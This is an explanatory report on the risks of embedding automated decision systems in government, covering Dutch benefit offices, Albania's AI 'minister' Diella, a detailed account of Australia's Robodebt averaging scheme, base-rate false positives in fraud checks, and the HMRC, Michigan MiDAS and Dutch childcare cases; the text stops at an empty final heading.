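# Risks from embedding automated decision systems in public and private institutions

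## What does it mean to build an automated decision system into an institution?

An automated decision system is software whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person or an action. Tax offices, benefit agencies, police forces and private companies all use them. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) include every system to which people have given some or all of the authority to decide, whatever technology it uses. That broad definition makes sense here because a person whose benefit stops has the same problem whether a simple formula or a neural network stopped it.

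Embedding an automated decision system means making it part of an institution's normal procedure, so that its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. For example, an agency has embedded a program if it sends the program's letters to claimants, but not if a caseworker only looks up a figure in it occasionally.

### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest systems apply fixed rules. In the Netherlands, a roadside camera photographs the number plate of a speeding car, and a computer uses the record to issue a fine. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) notes that driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit carries the same fine regardless of the circumstances. Anyone with the rulebook could work it out by hand.

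Statistical systems give each case a score, often a risk score that estimates how likely a person is to do something such as commit fraud, reoffend or leave a job. Staff then use the score to sort people. The British Department for Work and Pensions, for example, uses a machine-learning model to assess risk in claims for universal credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The developers of such a model choose the past cases it learns from, the outcome it should predict and the score at which a claim gets a closer look, but the weight given to each fact about a claimant is calculated from the data.

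Language models are programs that learn to read and write ordinary language by training on large amounts of text. People usually call a language model an agent if it can also take steps by itself, such as opening a form or submitting a request. Albania has an agent named Diella on e-Albania, the website where citizens obtain official documents. According to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, from the Albanian outlet 24 Ore, a citizen now only has to state a request in plain words. Diella then opens the right service and helps with the remaining steps until the document is ready.

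The difference matters most when something goes wrong. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings, points out that administrators can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but may be unable to explain or even reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny somebody a benefit.

### Four degrees of embedding

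The same software can have very different effects depending on where it sits in the procedure. We can distinguish four degrees of embedding, and Dutch public administration, which automated early, has examples of most of them.

1. The system advises. An official makes the decision and treats the output as one piece of evidence among several. Machine-learning tools that help FBI field offices triage threats belong here, so long as agents still judge each threat themselves.
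2. The output is the default. The system proposes an outcome, and an official has to confirm or override it. The Dutch student grants office worked this way by the early 1980s.
3. The system decides unless someone objects. Under a 1986 law, clerks at the same office typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided each application and printed the decision. A human being assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection.
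4. The system decides and acts. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe how Dutch child benefit changes when a child turns 6 or 12. The computer adjusts the payment in the background, and the parents do not receive the underlying decision unless they ask for it.

Real systems do not always fit into a single degree. The speed-camera fine lies somewhere between the last two. Computers send it with no human involvement and run much of the collection, but a driver can still appeal to the public prosecutor.

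A decision process can also be more automated in practice than on paper. In the student grants office of the early 1980s, regulations made officials responsible for assessing every application, but Bovens and Zouridis found that they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed.

A more recent example comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses of AI and meet extra requirements for those with serious consequences. Under the Biden administration, the extra requirements covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to "high-impact" systems, those that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that were flagged for the extra requirements in 2024 but not in 2025, including nine law-enforcement tools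 at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. That may well be true in each case, but the Dutch officials' regulations would have supported the same answer. The only way to test it is to look at how often staff depart from the system's output.

### From officials who judge to staff who design

As an institution moves along this scale, it mainly gives up discretion, meaning an official's or employee's freedom to judge a case on its facts and depart from the standard outcome. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal with citizens directly and have considerable discretion. He argued that their daily choices effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

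Discretion has a mixed record. Before computers, Dutch grant officers knew many of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also awarded women less money than men, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for a degree without help.

Bovens and Zouridis describe the change that followed in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge cases and computers at most keep the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through electronic forms and decision trees that leave them little room for judgment. In a system-level bureaucracy, only the staff who deal with complaints and objections handle individual cases. The other employees build and maintain the systems, manage the process or answer the public's questions.

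On this account, the freedom to interpret the law passes to the people who turn it into software. Statutes contain vague terms and a program needs exact ones, so a designer has to settle what counts as income or which travel costs qualify. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the Dutch student finance system contained a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading applies to every applicant until someone notices, whereas an officer with a theory about car owners affected only the students he happened to see from his window.

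Citizens also lose the chance to have their circumstances considered. Under the older Dutch traffic procedure, a driver who could show convincingly that a road sign had been missing might get the fine reduced. After the reform, the law no longer allowed this, and the collection agency had no staff equipped to consider such arguments.

Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff keep some leeway even in highly automated agencies, though it becomes harder to see. Where the law is complex, officials can influence the result through the information they enter. Zouridis and colleagues also identify data analysts as a newer group with wide freedom and few rules. Among other things, these analysts work out which kinds of case belong in the risk category.

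The account covers large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and in 2002 Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. It also fits systems with fixed rules best, because a designer chose each definition. With a statistical score or a language model, it seems less clear who holds the discretion, because the people who trained the model and the people who deployed it in the agency may both be unable to predict how it will treat an unusual case. These two groups often work for different employers. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the US federal AI uses that were fully operational and had a recorded origin.

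### Why institutions automate

The simplest reason institutions automate decisions is that they have too many cases and too few people. To check every return in full, a tax authority would need far more staff than any government gives it. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens submit each year, and that in 2014 computers decided 77% of child benefit applications. Officials handle the rest, which the system sets aside because of possible fraud or, for child benefit, because of a foreign element and missing data.

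These systems are also convenient for most of the people whose cases they handle. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the agency automatically fills in an application for child benefit, and in standard cases the parents only have to check it. They don't need to know beforehand that the benefit exists.

Programs also apply rules more consistently than officials, who may be influenced by details such as whether an applicant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies showing that the legal quality of decisions rises strongly when they are fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that encode the relevant rules. This is a real gain for anyone who has faced an official's prejudice, and critics of automation sometimes give it too little attention.

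The last argument for these systems is that they save time and money. Richard Sill of the Reason Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (2026) that AI applied to well-defined tasks speeds up routine work and frees employees for complex cases. He also notes that a screening system can delay a benefit payment by wrongly marking the application as suspicious. Mark and Morison quote a forecast that generative AI will bring the public sector productivity gains of $1.75 trillion a year by 2033, but the forecast comes from the Boston Consulting Group, which advises on such projects.

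Automation is easier in large, centralised institutions and where the law has an if/then structure. Laws that tell an official to weigh several interests are hard to translate into code. Bovens and Zouridis observe that once the first system is running, it creates pressure to standardise the steps around it, which makes the next system easier to introduce.

### How far it has gone

The best official count comes from the United States. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses across 56 federal agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. Brookings uses a higher 2024 total and puts the growth at 69%. Some of the increase reflects clearer reporting rules. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the list for Brookings, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and named NASA as another factor.

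The total is a poor guide to how much agencies use AI in decisions, since many entries concern back-office work and only 1,818 had reached a pilot or full operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The more relevant figure is the 445 uses that agencies themselves class as high-impact. Brookings found that, for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies had left out some of the required information on how they limit the risks, such as testing before launch and ways to appeal. The list also omits AI introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

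Elsewhere the records are thinner. Mark and Morison cite a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, which found that 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI and about 70% were piloting or planning it. They also report that the Dutch public register contained only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies had told auditors about. For business, they cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one function in 2024, up from 55% a year before. A company that only uses a chatbot to draft advertisements counts towards the 78%, so that figure is at best an upper bound on the share that let software make decisions about people.

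In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, the AI assistant on the e-Albania website, as minister in charge of public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. Tirana Times (2025) reported his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Rama was arguing against leaving these decisions to officials' discretion. He has called Albania "a nation of cousins", in which everyone knows someone, and *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24, quotes him as saying that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals.

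A year later, little of this had happened. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Rama had said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. He has since presented a new procurement model in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents while Diella manages a virtual file on each business, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that people will be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

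So Diella is far more embedded on paper than in practice, the reverse of the Dutch grants office. Its demonstrated use is helping people with forms. The government counts more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents since January 2025, figures it released in a video message in the avatar's voice.

The case still suggests that automating decisions can shift discretion to the people who configure the system. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella, and they allege that its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used the platform for irregularities. But an AI minister is of limited use against corruption if the people who configure it take bribes. It is also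 unsettled who would answer for a bad decision. The presidential decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, but ABC Color reports that the government never named a person legally responsible for its decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

Some people consider embedding these systems in institutions a secondary AI risk. They hold that its harms are smaller than those of AI takeover or catastrophic misuse, that they follow from other AI risks, or that they are the kind of bad administration that courts, auditors and legislatures can handle. Others consider it a primary risk that deserves priority in its own right. They can cite *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, in which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people can lose control of what matters to them through AI far weaker than the superintelligent systems in takeover scenarios.

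## How did one averaging rule create false debts for hundreds of thousands of Australians?

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software compared two sets of records and applied a fixed rule, without machine learning. The government then demanded money from anyone who could not show that the result was wrong. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation for the victims, put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

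This failure is unusually well documented. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses before its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview, which explains how the scheme worked and why it lasted.

### From tax records to a debt notice

People on Australian income support declare what they earn each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight falls as their earnings rise. The law makes the actual income of each fortnight the test, so that somebody who earns nothing for a few weeks gets help in those weeks. Employers, however, report pay to the tax office as a total, and they need not state the period more precisely than the financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used these totals to judge individual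 fortnights:

1. The department obtained the income that a person's employers had reported for a financial year, and its computer compared this with the income the person had declared.
2. Where the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure or gave no adequate explanation, the computer spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had named, often the whole year.
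4. The computer recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the averaged income exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit. The department could add a 10% penalty to the total.
5. The department took the money from current benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, or sent in debt collectors.

To see what step 3 does, suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half with no earnings. Suppose also that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

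| Illustrative case | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit per fortnight | Not applicable | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | Not applicable | A$450 |

The employer reports 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 for the year, which the computer averages to A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. The A$900 above the free amount reduces each fortnight's benefit by 0.5 × 900 = A$450, so the computer calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850. With the penalty, the department demands A$6,435 from someone who owes nothing.

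Every input to this calculation is correct. The person truthfully declared no income while on benefit, and the employer reported the right total for the year. The error comes entirely from assigning income to fortnights in which the person did not earn it.

The rule gives the right answer for someone with steady pay. A person who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, received benefits throughout and declared no income would owe 26 × 450 = A$11,700. But steady pay is a poor assumption for people on income support. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption suits neither people without standard full-time hours nor students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken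 Robodebt debts*, he warned about this in 2017 and thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

Human Services had its own evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation into six of the people involved, cites a December 2014 internal analysis of 866,857 customer records, which showed that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. That figure is an average, so the errors in individual cases like the one above could be much larger.

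When the department recalculated some debts from other evidence, it found that people sometimes owed as much as it had taken from them, or more. The A$1.763 billion is therefore the total of debts that the government had no legal basis to claim, and it must have overcharged people by less than that.

### Who had to prove what

Matching benefit records against tax records was an old practice. Before Robodebt, Human Services treated a discrepancy as a reason to look at a file. Its compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. Officers sometimes averaged income, but in limited circumstances and often because the recipient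 agreed that the result was accurate.

Robodebt removed most of the human review. After the online system's full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Employees who had received advice on "behavioural insights" deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

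The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by requiring recipients to show that they did not owe a debt, where previously the department had to find evidence that they did. If a recipient did not respond, the department treated the debt as proven. It had good reason to expect that many people would not respond, since only about 40% had made contact during trials in 2015. Many letters concerned benefits from years earlier, and the department sent them to whatever postal or online address it still had on file.

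People who did respond had other difficulties. The department asked about earnings from up to five years before, although its website had told people they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business. Other people logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that the computer would average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain the calculation.

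As in the Dutch student grants office after 1986, the system's decision stood unless someone objected. But Dutch students could get a human assessment by objecting, whereas in Australia the first step was an online form. People often learned of the debt only when a collector called. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The BBC's *Robodebt* reported that others took out loans or sold their cars to pay. Beach wrote that there are many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt claim, and the settlement includes relatives and others close to those who died who developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

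The department's reason was that it had too many cases and too few staff. Its planning documents described more unreviewed discrepancies than it could handle. Governments are entitled to recover overpayments, and checking every file would have been expensive. But Holmes noted that a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the 20,000 files officers were already examining each year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

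### What officials knew before the launch

Two departments were responsible. Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services looked after welfare policy and the law behind it. At meetings in October 2014, Human Services described its idea to Social Services. Two Social Services officials who attended later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had thought the idea laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. Neither told Human Services this.

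They asked for advice instead. On 7 November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, replied that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the resulting debts could be wrong in law. He could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court, particularly since Human Services had the power to ask employers for the real figures. On 18 December a departmental lawyer, Simon Jordan, formally advised in one sentence that such a debt might not be consistent with the legislation. Social Services had intended to drop the idea, but nobody there told Human Services before Christmas.

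At the end of December, Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, asked Human Services for ways to protect the integrity of welfare payments. In an interview the following month, he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Human Services put the averaging plan into its brief for ministers. The February 2015 version still included Social Services' advice that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

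By 3 March this caveat had disappeared. The draft budget proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the measure needed no legislation. It also falsely stated that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

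Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed, since it still involved 866,857 reviews and almost the same savings. She also observed that a lawful version would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits, which would certainly have met opposition. She found that Morrison knew the plan involved averaging, had read a few weeks earlier that it needed new legislation, and did not ask why that advice had disappeared. In her view, he thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled.

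### How the warnings failed

In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, and correctly explained that the fault lay in using averages in place of actual fortnightly income. Newspapers were already reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Holmes considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Tudge instead responded aggressively in the media. He used information about individual welfare recipients to discourage criticism, which Holmes called an abuse of his power.

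The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that the department could rely on averaged income "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no statute or case. Officials first gave the Ombudsman only this opinion. When he pressed them for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 document and said that Human Services had since changed the process by letting people correct the tax office data. But people could already do that under the original plan.

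In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported numerous technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules matched the law. Ministers cited this report against their critics for the next two years.

Tribunals came much closer to stopping the scheme. People could appeal their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. Social security law requires the government to give such decisions due regard, but Human Services corrected only the individual cases and carried on as before. It did not appeal, though an appeal would have produced a more authoritative ruling. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

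Human Services treated its staff's concerns much the same way. Colleen Taylor, an employee who later testified to the royal commission, tried to raise the problem internally in 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when departments design new programmes, and proper processes for managers to respond to staff feedback.

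In 2018 a tribunal decision that relied on an article by the law professor Terry Carney finally led the Department of Social Services to seek advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. The firm advised in an August draft that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

Two Federal Court cases brought the practice to an end. A recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, and in March government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, Amato, and announced on 19 November 2019, almost exactly five years after Mason's email, that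 it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

### Was the software at fault?

The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. The department launched the full system without properly evaluating the trials or testing the screens on users. But even if engineers had fixed all the software's defects, the false debt in the illustrative case would still have been A$5,850, because the program was correctly applying the rule that officials had given it.

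In the 2015 trials, employees did the work by hand, and they too relied on tax office figures to raise a debt when a person did not answer. So the rule could create false debts without automation.

Automation mainly added scale. No department could have employed enough officers to open 20,000 new files a week, and an officer who opened each file might have noticed that a claimant started a job in March. Automation also helped to hide the rule, because recipients and many of the tribunal members who heard their appeals could not easily see from the documents how the department had calculated a figure.

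The royal commission recommended that departments tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts see the underlying rules. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. These measures would probably have helped, since anyone who knew the averaging rule could have worked out an example like the one above in a few minutes. However, the Council of Social Service understood the rule by December 2016, and ministers could already have learned that it was unlawful. The scheme continued for almost three more years because people with authority over it chose to keep it running. Such delays are common with automated decisions.

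### Who paid and who answered for it

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action that recipients had started the previous November. The government then announced it would refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. In June 2021 the court approved a first settlement, which added A$112 million.

The royal commission's documents changed the legal position because they contained evidence of what particular officials had known. In September 2024 two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the first settlement so that they could add a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm it would probably cause. The two sides signed a new settlement of A$475 million in September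 2025. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, bringing the maximum to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier refunds and compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence. People who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show some loss, and anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. One objector complained that victims again had to prove something about a period when they had been in no position to keep evidence. According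 to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money that the government refunded or stopped claiming. Even so, the scheme lost money, although it had been forecast to save it.

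Individual officials have faced much milder consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of public servants, finished its investigation in September 2024 with several fines and demotions but no dismissals. Holmes had also referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest concerning one of the six. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the matter and concluded that an investigation was in the public interest.

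The investigation heard evidence in private over 35 days, and its report came out in March 2026. It found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

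These findings are less far-reaching than Holmes's, partly because the commission examined only whether six people had acted corruptly at particular moments. A minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt. But the two inquiries do disagree on some points. Holmes found that Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official, knew the explanation given to the Ombudsman was false, but the commission found no corrupt conduct on her part.

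The commission referred nobody for prosecution. Witnesses had made important admissions during its investigation, but a criminal court could not use them, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. De Somerville called the outcome "grossly disappointing". The commission made no recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the royal commission's proposals on the budget process and on cooperation with the Ombudsman.

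## Why do automated fraud checks accuse so many innocent people?

Robodebt created false debts because its rule was wrong. A fraud check with a reasonable rule and working software can also accuse many innocent people, because most claimants are honest and even a low error rate among them produces many false accusations.

Suppose a welfare agency checks 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud. The check catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people. It therefore flags 800 guilty people and 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950 innocent ones. Of the 5,750 people flagged, 86% are innocent. Statisticians call the innocent people who are flagged false positives, and the share of fraudsters in the population the base rate.

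If p is the base rate, d the share of fraudsters the check catches and f the share of honest people it flags, then

share of flagged people who are innocent = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

| Base rate | Fraudsters caught | Honest people flagged | Guilty among flagged | Innocent among flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 86% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 83% |
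| 1% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 55% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |

Catching every fraudster barely changes the result. Flagging fewer honest people helps much more, but even a check that wrongly flags only one honest person in a hundred still flags more innocent people than guilty ones. A vendor could truthfully call the first check 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

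The first check is still far better than chance. If investigators picked 5,750 claimants at random, they could expect to find about 58 fraudsters, compared with 800 using the check. So a high share of false positives is not in itself a reason to abandon a check. How the agency treats the people it flags matters a great deal, and the agencies below treated them very differently.

### British child benefit: suspend first, ask later

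HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. In 2024 HMRC started comparing claims with travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how often the comparison was wrong.

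For the pilot, the Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline data and flagged to HMRC those who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC investigated 4,183 of them and found 2,245 ineligible and 1,938 eligible. The comparison wrongly flagged only about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample, but they made up 46% of the cases HMRC investigated.

Experienced staff spared 527 of these people any trouble by finding evidence in payroll records that they still had a job in Britain. HMRC stopped paying the others as soon as it opened an enquiry, and asked them to prove where they lived.

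In August 2025 HMRC began applying the check much more widely. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

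Without the payroll check, the flaws in the travel data mattered more. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The comparison covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who came home through the Republic of Ireland. Some claimants came under suspicion over a child born after the supposed absence. Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

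The National Audit Office's count from April 2026 shows that 14,156 of the 23,794 (59%) were eligible for the benefit and 9,010 (38%) were ineligible, with 628 (3%) undecided. This is a better guide to entitlement than the widely reported figure of 17,048, which HMRC's head gave to a parliamentary committee. According to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), he was counting people whose payments had resumed by the end of December 2025. HMRC therefore appears to have restored some payments that it later stopped again or is still examining.

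The 59% is also uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably helped some who had moved. But it also ended payments to people who did not reply. PublicTechnology reports that about 5,600 had not responded by the end of December and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many probably had, but as with Robodebt, a failure to reply is weak evidence, and a large part of the 38% seems to be based on it.

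HMRC says its staff, not software, made every decision to suspend a payment, but they evidently failed to catch most of the false flags. In an assessment before the rollout, HMRC had described the effect on eligible claimants as a "small additional administrational burden" for less than 1% of recipients. The percentage was right, since the 14,156 families affected were about 0.2% of the 6.9 million recipients. But those families lost income without notice and had to prove that they lived in the UK.

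HMRC limited the damage by reacting within two to four weeks. It brought back a simpler payroll check, apologised and backdated the payments it restored. It closed 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. When it resumed in March 2026, it opened only 50 new cases a week and gave claimants at least a month to answer before stopping any money. HMRC later wrote to a parliamentary committee that the check had returned to routine use under closer control. HMRC estimates the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, and the National Audit Office encouraged it to keep trying new methods. That seems reasonable, because asking for evidence before stopping payment costs the agency a few weeks of benefit per case and removes most of the harm to people flagged by mistake.

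### Michigan: the software decides that it was fraud

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using MiDAS, a program that processed unemployment claims and checked them for fraud. Until August 2015 it also decided by itself whether claimants had committed fraud. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the program flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

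The 93% error rate does not apply to all 53,633 cases. According to Government Technology, the agency admitted that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people while the program ran without human backup. It was then still reviewing about 28,000 findings that had involved some human work, which had a lower but still significant error rate. Bridge Michigan reports a later total of 40,000 people whom the program accused despite their valid claims.

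The rarity of fraud can explain some of the false accusations, but MiDAS also had a very low standard of proof. Fraud requires intent, but the program looked for discrepancies in records. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how it sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a missing reply as proof that they had lied. Michigan then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value.

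The state agreed to major reforms in 2017 and settled with victims for $20 million in 2022. It also hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, nearly four times the amount of the settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The benefits office of the Dutch tax administration pays working parents a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. It pays in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to the money. From 2013 the office gave applications a risk score using a statistical model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, and a 2021 Amnesty International study found that they received no explanation of the score.

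One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although foreigners who live lawfully in the country can also claim. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The authority also found that officials themselves had used nationality when they looked for organised fraud.

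Parents selected for a check faced much worse than an enquiry. They had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves and show that they had done so. If they could not document the full amount, the office took back the whole year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother could prove payments of only €11,500, she owed the full €10,000. A proportional rule would have cost her a few hundred euros.

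The office also refused payment plans to parents it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence. It could deduct the debt from other benefits, so a dispute about childcare could also reduce a family's help with rent and health insurance. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the Dutch opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes an extreme example from a recent court case. The office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, though part of this was justified. In 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her with €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She said she lost two homes because of the debts.

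### How much of the harm came from the model?

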